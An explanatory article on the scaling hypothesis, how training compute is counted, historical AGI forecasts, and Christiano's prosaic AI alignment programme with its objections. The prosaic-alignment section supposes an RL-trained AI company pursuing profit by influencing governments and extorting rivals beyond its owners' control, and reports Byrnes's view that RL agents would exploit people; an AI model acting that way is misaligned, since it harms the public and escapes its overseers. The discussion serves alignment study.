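# Reaching advanced AI by scaling existing methods, and the use of compute thresholds in policy

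## What compute is and how it is spent on a model

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) if given enough computing power and data. On this view, most of the remaining work is building larger versions of systems that engineers already know how to build. The claim matters outside research because several laws now use the computing power spent on a model to determine whether its developer has extra duties.

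AGI here means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. This excludes manual work and does not require the system to be conscious or to think as a person does. Some writers instead want a system that matches experts in every field, others want one that could take over most office jobs, and others care more about how quickly it learns a new task than about any list of tasks. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

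In AI, "compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Most of the models at issue are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI described in 2020, is a good example to work through because OpenAI published its size, data and compute. Few developers of leading models still publish this information.

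### From random numbers to a working model

A language model is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training starts from random values, so the model's output is gibberish at first.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its collection of web pages contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

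Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats a cycle that Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model receives a batch of text and, at each position, assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, using only the tokens before it. The training program then calculates an error, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave less probability to the actual next token. It works backwards through the formula to find how each parameter contributed to the loss, a procedure called backpropagation, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the actual text more probable. The cycle then repeats with the next batch. People don't need to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that actually comes next.

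*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training GPT-3 in this way on 300 billion tokens, mostly in batches of 3.2 million, which works out at around 100,000 adjustments. The run used some sources more heavily than others. Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, made up 60% of the training mix, yet the run got through less than half of it, while it went over the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia 3.4 times. Compute is counted from the number of tokens processed, including repeats, rather than the size of the dataset.

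A pretrained model can usefully continue text, but it is not yet an assistant. In a second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Raschka writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model use it. Raschka's "later training" also includes supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples. The two descriptions differ on how much the second stage adds, and this can't be determined from the amount of compute used. GPT-3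 as Brown and colleagues tested it had neither kind of later training, so its published compute is all pretraining.

The last stage is inference, the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the model reads a prompt, gives each possible next token a probability, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model can still learn, in a sense, from examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 76% on a test of guessing the last word of a passage when it was given no examples, and 86% when the prompt contained a few solved ones. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so the compute used for one reply can vary greatly.

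### Counting the calculations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total, like a distance in kilometres. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse because many writers abbreviate both as "FLOPs". One common unit invites the same mistake. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP per second gets through in a day, and it is a total in spite of the "per second" in its name:

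10^15 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

The compute of a training run follows from two numbers, the parameters and the tokens. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass has to work out two things: how the error depends on each parameter, and how it depends on each intermediate result inside the model. Each of these costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 FLOP. That gives 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and for the whole run:

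training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule ignores attention, the step in which the model compares the tokens of a passage with one another. Brown and colleagues estimate that attention usually took less than 10% of total compute for the models of the time. Kaplan and colleagues calculate the compute for attention per token as 2 × layers × passage length × width of the model. For GPT-3, with 96 layers, a passage length of 2,048 tokens and a width of 12,288, this gives about 4.8 billion FLOP, or 1.4% of the 350 billion used by the rest of the forward pass. The share grows with the length of the passage, so the rule is most accurate for short passages.

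Another adjustment, which matters more for recent models, is to count only the parameters that each token uses when applying the rule. T5, an earlier Google model, sends each token through only half of its parameters, so Brown and colleagues count 3 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. Many newer models use a much smaller fraction of their parameters for each token.

For GPT-3 the sum is short:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

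Brown and colleagues start from the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10^23 operations. They also give the total as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which matches, since one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. A machine running at a steady petaflop per second would take about ten years to finish the computation. The published figure comes from the same rule, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic and the units, but not how many operations the chips performed.

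The same count gives rough estimates for inference and RL. Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so GPT-3 would have to process 900 billion tokens, three times its training text, before inference had used as much compute as training. In RL, generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and roughly 6 more if the developer then trains on it. An estimate of training compute based only on pretraining tokens will therefore be too low for a model with a long RL stage.

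### From 10^23 to 10^27

Most developers publish neither parameter nor token counts, so outsiders have to estimate compute. The research nonprofit Epoch AI maintains the main collection of estimates. According to the documentation in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI counts operations where it can and otherwise works from the hardware. The documentation's example of good evidence is a laboratory disclosing that it ran 30,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip) for 45 days. An H100 reaches roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at best. If the chips averaged 40% of that, the run used about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP; at 30%, it used 3.5 × 10^25. Epoch AI prefers to count operations because the hardware method requires guessing this percentage.

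The table places four models on one scale. Each extra unit in the exponent means ten times as much compute.

| Order of magnitude | Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | Brown and colleagues |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 67 | Epoch AI |
| 10^26 | Grok-3 (xAI, 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | about 1,500 | Epoch AI |
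| 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | about 3,000 | Our World in Data |

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and its estimate is well above that threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is closer to the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch AI labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 probable. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate in the collection, just short of 10^27. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

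These figures have wide margins of error. Even an estimate that Epoch AI marks "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about thirty. Where a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the actual figure was 1.0 × 10^24. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure.

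In a rare disclosure in December 2026, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect and co-leader of the 2020 scaling study, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often far less. The total includes RL, according to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Because the claim covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more. Still, a model can evidently be among the most capable of its year with less compute than Grok-3 took in early 2025.

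### Loss and log-perplexity

Compute measures what goes into a model. The usual measure of what comes out of pretraining is the loss, the same error that the training program pushes down. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose (the percentages are invented) that a model behaves as follows:

- after "I", it gives "really" a probability of 5%;
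- after "I really", it gives "like" 40%;
- after "I really like", it gives "chocolate" 5%.

The loss on this sentence is the average of the negative natural logarithms of each probability, which are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.00, so the loss is 2.30. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 10, which means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. If a better model gave "chocolate" 10% instead of 5%, the loss would fall to 2.07.

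Because of the logarithm, confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A word to which the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing, while one it gave 0.1% adds 6.9. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257 would have a loss of 10.8. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of older text, where the previous record was 35.8. This is a fall in log-perplexity from 3.58 to 3.02.

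Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. With logarithms to base 2, as Greene shows, the loss summed over a text is the number of bits that an ideal compression program would need to store it with the model's help. The three predicted words above would take about 10 bits. This is why Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, can describe the core of modern AI in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor on a very large body of data. The essay proposes that developers compare their models by this number of bits.

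Loss is an average over tokens, so two losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Pretraining loss also does not depend on the RL stage, as Kaplan points out. Two models with identical pretraining losses could therefore differ greatly in how well they write code, if one was trained on it far more during RL.

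## The scaling hypothesis and what it claims

The scaling hypothesis descends from a view held in the early 1970s by Hans Moravec, later a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought AI research lacked computing power, because his own computer was far too slow to do even simple stereo vision in real time. Most AI researchers then thought the field lacked ideas. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, held that existing machines were fast enough for human-level AI and that a few theoretical breakthroughs were missing, as Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

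### Forecasts from hardware

To estimate how much computing a mind needs, Moravec took a part of the nervous system whose job is well understood and compared it with a program that does the same job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) uses the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so:

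100 instructions × 10^6 points × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14. He expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s.

Moravec's estimate for the brain was uncertain. It had been 10^12 in 1974 and 10^13 in the mid-1980s, and it rose again when he began to scale up by volume instead of by number of neurons. It also covers only running a finished mind. He expected separate computers, perhaps a thousand times faster, to do the training. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, GPT-3's training run would take about a century on a machine that executes 10^14 instructions per second, and about five weeks on one a thousand times faster.

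Moravec was further off about who would pay. He assumed that nobody would dedicate a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitating one person, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest one available to any researcher. Hanson pointed out that if it was the median, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. OpenAI later moved partly in that direction by concentrating a large amount of computing power on GPT-3.

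Shane Legg, who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind, used the hardware trend to forecast when roughly human-level AGI would arrive. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) put the most likely year at 2025 and the average at 2028, with a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. He thought that computing power was no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range required explaining why other experts disagreed. Legg replied that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing together, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates.

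More computing power doesn't produce an algorithm by itself, so the forecast needs a reason to expect one. Legg gave his in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. When compute and data both grow exponentially, an algorithm that can use more of both becomes more valuable, so more people look for one. Once they find it, extra compute and data become more valuable too, which attracts more investment. This explains why people would search, but not why they would succeed by a given date. Legg still put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he has since kept those odds for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects an AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six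 years later.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, drew a related conclusion from the history of AI research. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that can use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first and then stops helping, while simpler methods benefit from the falling price of computation.

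Sutton's examples come from four fields. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concludes that search (trying out many possibilities) and learning seem to scale without limit.

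Sutton chose these cases after the results were in, and he doesn't count the problems on which extra computation achieved little. The vision example is also less clear-cut than the others because, as he notes, modern networks still use convolution, a human-designed feature that applies the same pattern detector across an image. The evidence supports building less human knowledge into AI systems, but it can't show that the learning methods of 2019 needed no further ideas. Sutton doesn't claim that they were enough, and he has since become a critic of language models as a route to AGI.

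### What GPT-3 showed

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had known Moravec's argument since the mid-2000s and thought it ludicrous, because he believed algorithms required deep insight that nobody could buy along with the hardware. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he calls GPT-3 the crucial test. It was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and had nearly the same design, so if scale mattered little, the results should have been unimpressive.

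Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. They then tested how well each model did at few-shot learning, their term for learning from solved examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Some tasks were artificial ones that the training text was unlikely to contain. The table gives the largest model's percentage of correct answers.

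| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stray symbols from a word | 8 | 45 | 67 |
| Unscramble a word, first and last two letters fixed | 9 | 26 | 40 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Multiple-choice analogies from a college entrance exam | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| Trivia questions | 64 | 68 | 71 |

College applicants averaged 57% on the analogies. The symbol task is better evidence of learning from the prompt, because GPT-3 could rarely do the task without examples. Brown and colleagues leave open how often a model learns a task from scratch this way and how often it recognizes one from its training.

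Larger models generally benefited more from examples, and arithmetic improved abruptly with size. The model with 13 billion parameters solved about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems, but less than 10% of every other kind of arithmetic problem. GPT-3 scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit. To check for memorization, Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting a calculation.

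Scale didn't help on every task. No model could reverse the letters in a word. The models were also tested on whether one statement follows from another, with questions that people had written to fool language models. Every smaller model scored at chance, and GPT-3 did only slightly better.

### Why larger networks might generalize

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020), an essay on these results, did much to popularize the term "scaling hypothesis". Its explanation starts from the idea that a large network contains a vast number of smaller sub-models, each of which fits some of the data. The sub-models that memorize examples or rely on superficial patterns are the quickest to learn, so a small network, or one trained on narrow data, never gets past them.

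Addition shows how a network could shift from memorizing examples to learning a general rule. Branwen guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space the rule needs. There are only 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, so memorizing them would take less space than the rule. But there are a million sums for numbers below 1,000 and ten billion for numbers below 100,000. With enough varied examples, the rule becomes the most compact way to predict the text, and training favours it. Similarly, if the text contains countless tasks that differ slightly, a general procedure for working out the task from its context takes less space than a separate solution for each. This procedure is few-shot learning.

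Branwen presents this as a likely mix of several theories still under debate, and GPT-3's arithmetic only partly fits it. A model that had learned the rule for addition should be able to add numbers of any length, yet GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit numbers and 10% on five-digit numbers. Branwen attributes the drop to the way tokens split up long numbers, since writing them with commas markedly improved five-digit addition. Tokenization may explain some of the drop, but the model could also have learned a set of partial rules.

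A second argument explains why predicting text should demand so much in the first place. Branwen describes training as a descent in bits per character, with figures that he offers only as illustrations:

- A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits.
- Learning how common each letter is brings this to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4.
- Associations between words bring it below 3, and the first sentences that make sense appear at around 2.
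- Somewhere between 1 and 2, the text sounds human for a few sentences.
- People predicting the same text reach about 0.7.

The remaining gap between models and people contains the mistakes that people would call failures of understanding, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later. Such mistakes are rare, so each kind adds almost nothing to the average prediction error. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and keeping track of who is alive reduces it by less than 0.0001 bits. A model that predicted as well as people do would have to get all of this right.

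The same numbers are a reason for doubt, because training does little to reinforce an ability that barely lowers the loss. Branwen says the argument never convinced him before GPT-3, and compares it to a magic trick. Many methods would produce intelligence given unlimited resources. GPT-3 mattered to him because it suggested that the necessary resources were within reach.

### Strong and weak versions

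Under the strong scaling hypothesis, as Branwen defines it, researchers who have an architecture that keeps working as it grows can simply train larger networks on varied data. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. Under the weak version, AGI needs enormous compute, but compute is not enough. Researchers would also have to invent and tune its components one by one, and these would do different jobs, as the parts of a brain do. Branwen attributed this view to DeepMind in 2020, and it fits what Legg told Patel in 2023, that lasting memory would need a new architecture and real creativity would need search.

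Both versions go beyond a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to measurements. The one that Branwen takes from the GPT-3 results is:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in petaflop/s-days

The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. In his essay, Branwen asks what such a model could do and answers that he doesn't know, and that he knows of nobody who does. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. Branwen thought it had halved, but his comparison mixes base-2 and natural logarithms. This modest drop in loss came with a large change in what the model could do, and the formula doesn't show where such changes happen.

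The bitter lesson is a separate claim about which research succeeds. It could be entirely right even if nobody has yet invented the general method that leads to AGI.

The argument for the strong version needs four premises:

1. Loss keeps falling predictably as compute and data grow.
2. Lower loss, with the training built on it, brings general ability.
3. Developers can get enough compute and data.
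4. No needed ability lies outside what these methods can learn.

Branwen lists ways the project might have failed, and they cover all four premises. The scaling curves might not have held. The models might have kept learning facts without ever learning to reason. The necessary text might not have existed, or abstraction might have required a different architecture. GPT-3 provided the most direct evidence on the first premise, because the loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute increased another hundredfold.

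A scaling law covers only the first premise. In the weak version of the hypothesis, scale is necessary but the fourth premise is false. If the third premise is false, AGI could still be possible with existing methods but too expensive to build. By Branwen's own extrapolation, which he calls irresponsible, a model would match people at predicting text with 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or about 7 × 10^29 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's estimated total compute is about 700 times smaller. That doesn't necessarily make it less capable, because the second premise also includes training beyond prediction.

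Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen (2022) reported that the curves had not bent. He also suggested, correctly, that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden advance. Two of his other predictions bear on the fourth premise, and neither has clearly come true. He expected the largest vision models to become robust to images altered to cause errors, and he expected lifelong learning, in which a model keeps learning while in use, to come naturally from continued training. In later notes, he called the first prediction unproven, partly because researchers had turned to smaller models. He wrote that the second had strong support from research, but that developers did not yet use lifelong learning in practice.

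### What counts as an existing method

The hypothesis depends heavily on what "existing methods" means, and AI developers have changed their methods considerably since 2020. One way to judge a change is to ask whether the older method could have achieved the same gain with more compute. If it could, the change reduces the compute needed and is consistent with the hypothesis. If it could not, the gain required something that scaling the older method would not have provided.

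Mixture-of-experts models pass this test fairly easily. They divide part of the network into sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, mainly to save compute. Google was already building such models in 2020, but according to a later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the versions of 2025 hardly resemble those of 2021.

It is harder to say whether RL on reasoning, which trains a model on problems it works through at length, fits the scaling hypothesis. RL is older than GPT-3, and Branwen had already imagined a far larger model as the core of an agent that learned and planned across thousands of tasks, including coding. His version of the hypothesis therefore allowed for RL on reasoning, but a version that relies on predicting text alone does not. Legg's view that creativity needs search raises a similar problem. If long reasoning counts as a search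 through possible solutions, developers have added search using methods that Sutton would call general. It is less clear whether a bigger GPT-3 would have acquired the same skill without this training, and nobody has funded a test.

With tool use, the model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the prompt. People were using GPT-3 to operate web browsers soon after OpenAI opened it to outside developers in July 2020. The learning method need not change, but some of the resulting ability comes from the browser or calculator. Whether this counts as scaling depends on whether the hypothesis is about the network or the whole system.

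An added long-term memory would be the most serious challenge to the strong hypothesis. Legg told Patel that a model has a prompt, which resembles working memory, and parameters, which change slowly over trillions of tokens. People also have something in between, which lets them remember a name the next day after hearing it once. If a model can remember well enough by rereading a file of notes, memory is just another use of tools. If continued training is good enough, Branwen's prediction was right. If the solution is a new component with its own way of learning, the strong hypothesis was wrong about memory, even if that component also improves with scale.

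On a loose reading, "existing methods" covers any large neural network that learns from data. Almost every future success would then support the hypothesis, and a supporter could blame any failure on too little compute, so no result could refute it. On a strict reading, the term means building larger versions of GPT-3 with the same method, in which the model learns to predict the next token of web text and uses every parameter for every token. The strict version of the hypothesis is already false as an account of how AI advances, because the leading models depend on reinforcement learning and many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Branwen never held the strict view, and called GPT-3's architecture obsolete when he praised its results.

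A usable version of the scaling hypothesis has to fix the list of methods at some date and allow later changes only if more compute could have replaced them. It also needs a point at which the absence of AGI would count against it. Branwen challenged sceptics to name the task and the number that would change their minds, but his strong hypothesis doesn't specify such a point for any amount of compute. Legg did commit to a range of dates, which ends in 2036.

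## Prosaic AGI, or advanced AI without new ideas about intelligence

Whether AGI needs new ideas matters to safety researchers because they have to decide what kind of system to prepare for. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), Paul Christiano argued that they should concentrate on AGI built from existing ideas. Christiano was then finishing a doctorate in learning theory and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

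He defined prosaic AGI as AGI that people can build without learning anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is, and without running into "unknown unknowns", meaning things nobody knew to look for. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce fast human thinking, and that developers could connect it to simple mechanisms such as attention and short-term and long-term memory. Some variant of RL could then train the whole system to think at a human level, perhaps using imitation learning (copying what people do), model-based RL (planning with a learned model of the world) or hierarchical RL (splitting a long task into shorter ones).

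Christiano claimed only a reasonable chance, more than 10%, of building prosaic AGI. He knew of no convincing argument against it. He thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data do surprisingly well compared with methods that require an understanding of how to think. Sutton drew much the same lesson three years later.

### Why Christiano would start with this case

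In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano defined "alignment" narrowly, saying that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. An aligned AI in this sense can still make mistakes.

If developers build prosaic AGI fairly soon, Christiano expects them to train it with RL, because other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. RL needs a reward that a computer can calculate. He imagines a company run entirely by software, with profit as its reward. A powerful version might beat human companies at making cheap goods, and also at influencing governments and extorting rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only as long as they controlled its hardware and its reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what the shareholders actually want.

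A commenter objected that reward shapes a system during training but need not become its goal. Christiano agreed that reinforcement learning might produce a system that earns a lot of reward without trying to. He still thought nobody knew how to choose rewards that would lead a system to do what humans want.

Developers could respond by limiting what such systems may do on their own. But anyone who ignored the limits would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might overtake everyone else. Christiano thought people could probably handle this, though he saw a significant risk of failure.

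Christiano disputes the common assumption that safety researchers will know what to do once they have the real system, because prosaic AGI by definition brings no deep surprise that could supply the missing insight. Developers would learn which design works, and safety research might go several times faster, but it would face the same problem. In 2016 a researcher could already write a program that might become prosaic AGI with enough compute and adjustment, but nobody could write a comparable program for the leading ideas about alignment, such as having an AI infer people's preferences from their behaviour or follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers therefore had little reason to wait for prosaic AGI before working on alignment.

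This step is weaker than it looks, because researchers can learn nothing new about intelligence from a system and still find it useful for alignment. For example, developers can now use people's ratings of answers to train models to follow instructions in ordinary language, largely because pretraining on text produced models that understand those instructions. Ordinary progress in capability gave safety researchers something they had lacked. It may not be enough, since people have to be able to judge the answers.

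Christiano also gives a reason to favour the prosaic case even if it is unlikely. He guesses that an hour of alignment work matters about ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later, and prosaic AGI is the kind most likely to come early. Suppose that prosaic AGI has a 10% chance and would come within 15 years, while every other kind would come later:

- prosaic AGI: 0.10 × 10 = 1.0
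- any other AGI: 0.90 × 1 = 0.9

The unlikely case then deserves slightly more than half of the effort. This result depends mostly on the factor of ten, which Christiano bases only on a rule of thumb about diminishing returns. *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an abandoned draft by Nanda, presents a similar argument for acting as though AGI will be prosaic even if the chance of that is only 10%, since researchers can change course later. Nanda also gives the counterargument that it might be better to plan for a longer wait, because recruiting and training more researchers may multiply the work done later and has to start early.

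### How prosaic AGI differs from the scaling hypothesis

People often treat prosaic AGI and the scaling hypothesis as the same idea. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* quotes Christiano's definition and then restates it as the assumption that current techniques will produce AGI "if scaled far enough". But the scaling hypothesis is the claim that AGI will come from more compute and data, whereas AGI is prosaic if it is built without new ideas about intelligence, however much ordinary engineering it takes. Christiano's original list of ingredients for prosaic AGI included long-term memory, which would count against the strong scaling hypothesis if it needed a new component.

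| Possible route to AGI | Strong scaling hypothesis | Prosaic AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A much larger model of the current kind is enough, and nobody learns anything new about intelligence | Yes | Yes |
| Developers add a long-term memory built from known ideas, and no amount of compute could have replaced it | No | Yes |
| A much larger model is enough, and studying it reveals a principle of intelligence that nobody suspected | Yes | No |
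| Researchers discover a fundamentally different learning algorithm | No | No |

The third route is possible because Christiano's definition, unlike the scaling hypothesis, also covers what people learn from building the system. In practice, though, most ways for scaling to succeed would produce prosaic AGI. The forum question *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* infers that if scaling is a plausible route and the richest laboratories take it, prosaic AGI is the most likely kind. But prosaic AGI would not imply that scaling had succeeded, because known parts can be combined in ways that more compute would not replace.

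In *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) says he thinks scaled-up approximation, his term for what neural networks do, dominates at present, but that AGI will combine it with search and other approaches. He discusses hybrids such as AlphaGo, the Go program that paired neural networks with search. An AGI built as a larger system of the same kind could be prosaic even if scaling a network alone would never have produced it. Bennett's own proposal also includes a less familiar principle, which favours the weakest constraints on what a system does. An AGI that depended on this principle would be harder to classify.

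*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a central disagreement among forecasters over whether scaling existing designs will be enough to reach AGI or whether fundamentally new approaches are needed. The middle ground between these positions is easy to overlook. The paper's account of the optimistic side, however, includes tool use, document retrieval, written-out reasoning and gradual improvements in architecture, which makes it closer to prosaic AGI than to scaling alone.

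### Prosaic alignment as a research programme

Prosaic alignment is research on how to align AGI, assuming it will be prosaic. A researcher can pursue it without believing that scaling is enough, or even that prosaic AGI is likely. The assumption makes the work fairly concrete, because researchers can try their methods on existing systems. AISafety.info lists these approaches: imitating people, learning from their preferences, debate, and iterated distillation and amplification.

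Debate and iterated distillation and amplification are attempts to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person. Proponents hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, so the judge can reach the right answer even if unable to work it out alone. In iterated distillation and amplification, as Nanda explains it, developers start with a weak assistant that they trust. A person splits a hard task among many copies of it, and together they form a slower but more capable system. Developers then train a new model that needs less compute to imitate that system, and repeat the process with the new model.

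People have since used the term more loosely. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay about filtering violence out of a story-writing model, calls prosaic alignment "the most popular paradigm in modern AI alignment". Some people even apply the term to any work that makes current models behave better. One forum commenter argued that if superintelligence never arrives, prosaic alignment is the only kind there is. Another replied that this doesn't follow from the original definition, because "prosaic" never meant "dumb". Christiano was trying to align systems far more capable than people. A filter that stops a chatbot from swearing is prosaic alignment in the loose sense, but it does little for his programme unless researchers learn something from it about those more capable systems.

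### Objections

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, rejected the programme's basic premise. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in 2019, Christiano summarised their view of aligning prosaic AGI as "that seems probably impossible". On this view, nobody can align an AGI without first understanding intelligence much more deeply, so researchers should work on that first.

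Christiano had already answered this objection in his 2016 essay. He argued that showing a problem can't be solved requires ruling out every possible solution, and that no argument about prosaic AGI came close to that standard. He added that if the problem is insoluble, people need to find out early, because they would then have to agree not to build such systems. In the interview he gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve the problem on paper in advance, though he said that his numbers were made up and that years of debate had not uncovered the source of the disagreement. His argument rebuts a confident claim that the problem is insoluble, but it gives little reason to expect a solution.

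A different worry is that AGI will depend on insights that change the safety problem. AI researcher Joscha Bach estimates in AI Impacts' *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* that between 12 and 200 regularities comparable to backpropagation still have to be understood. If he is right, AGI will not be prosaic. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that today's language models are easy to make helpful and honest because they learn mostly by imitating people. He expects future AI to become competent through RL, which he thinks leads a system to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. He says in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that he studies "brain-like" AGI, roughly an RL agent that plans with a learned model of the world, and that language models are profoundly different from it.

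Byrnes's objection is serious for research that relies on the good behaviour of language models. It is weaker against the 2016 argument, which assumed that AGI would come from RL and listed model-based RL among its ingredients. Whether brain-like AGI is prosaic depends on how new its learning algorithm is. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* makes a useful distinction in an assumption that Byrnes adopts only for the sake of argument: a different network architecture would not be enough to make an algorithm fundamentally different from deep neural networks.

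Christiano answers the general worry by arguing that different kinds of AI share many alignment problems. He told AI Impacts that even aligning expert systems, which follow rules written by people, would involve much of the same reasoning, and that powerful AI would probably involve learning, whatever other methods it used. But he conceded that his own approach might be useless for an AGI that wasn't built by searching for behaviour that works well in practice.

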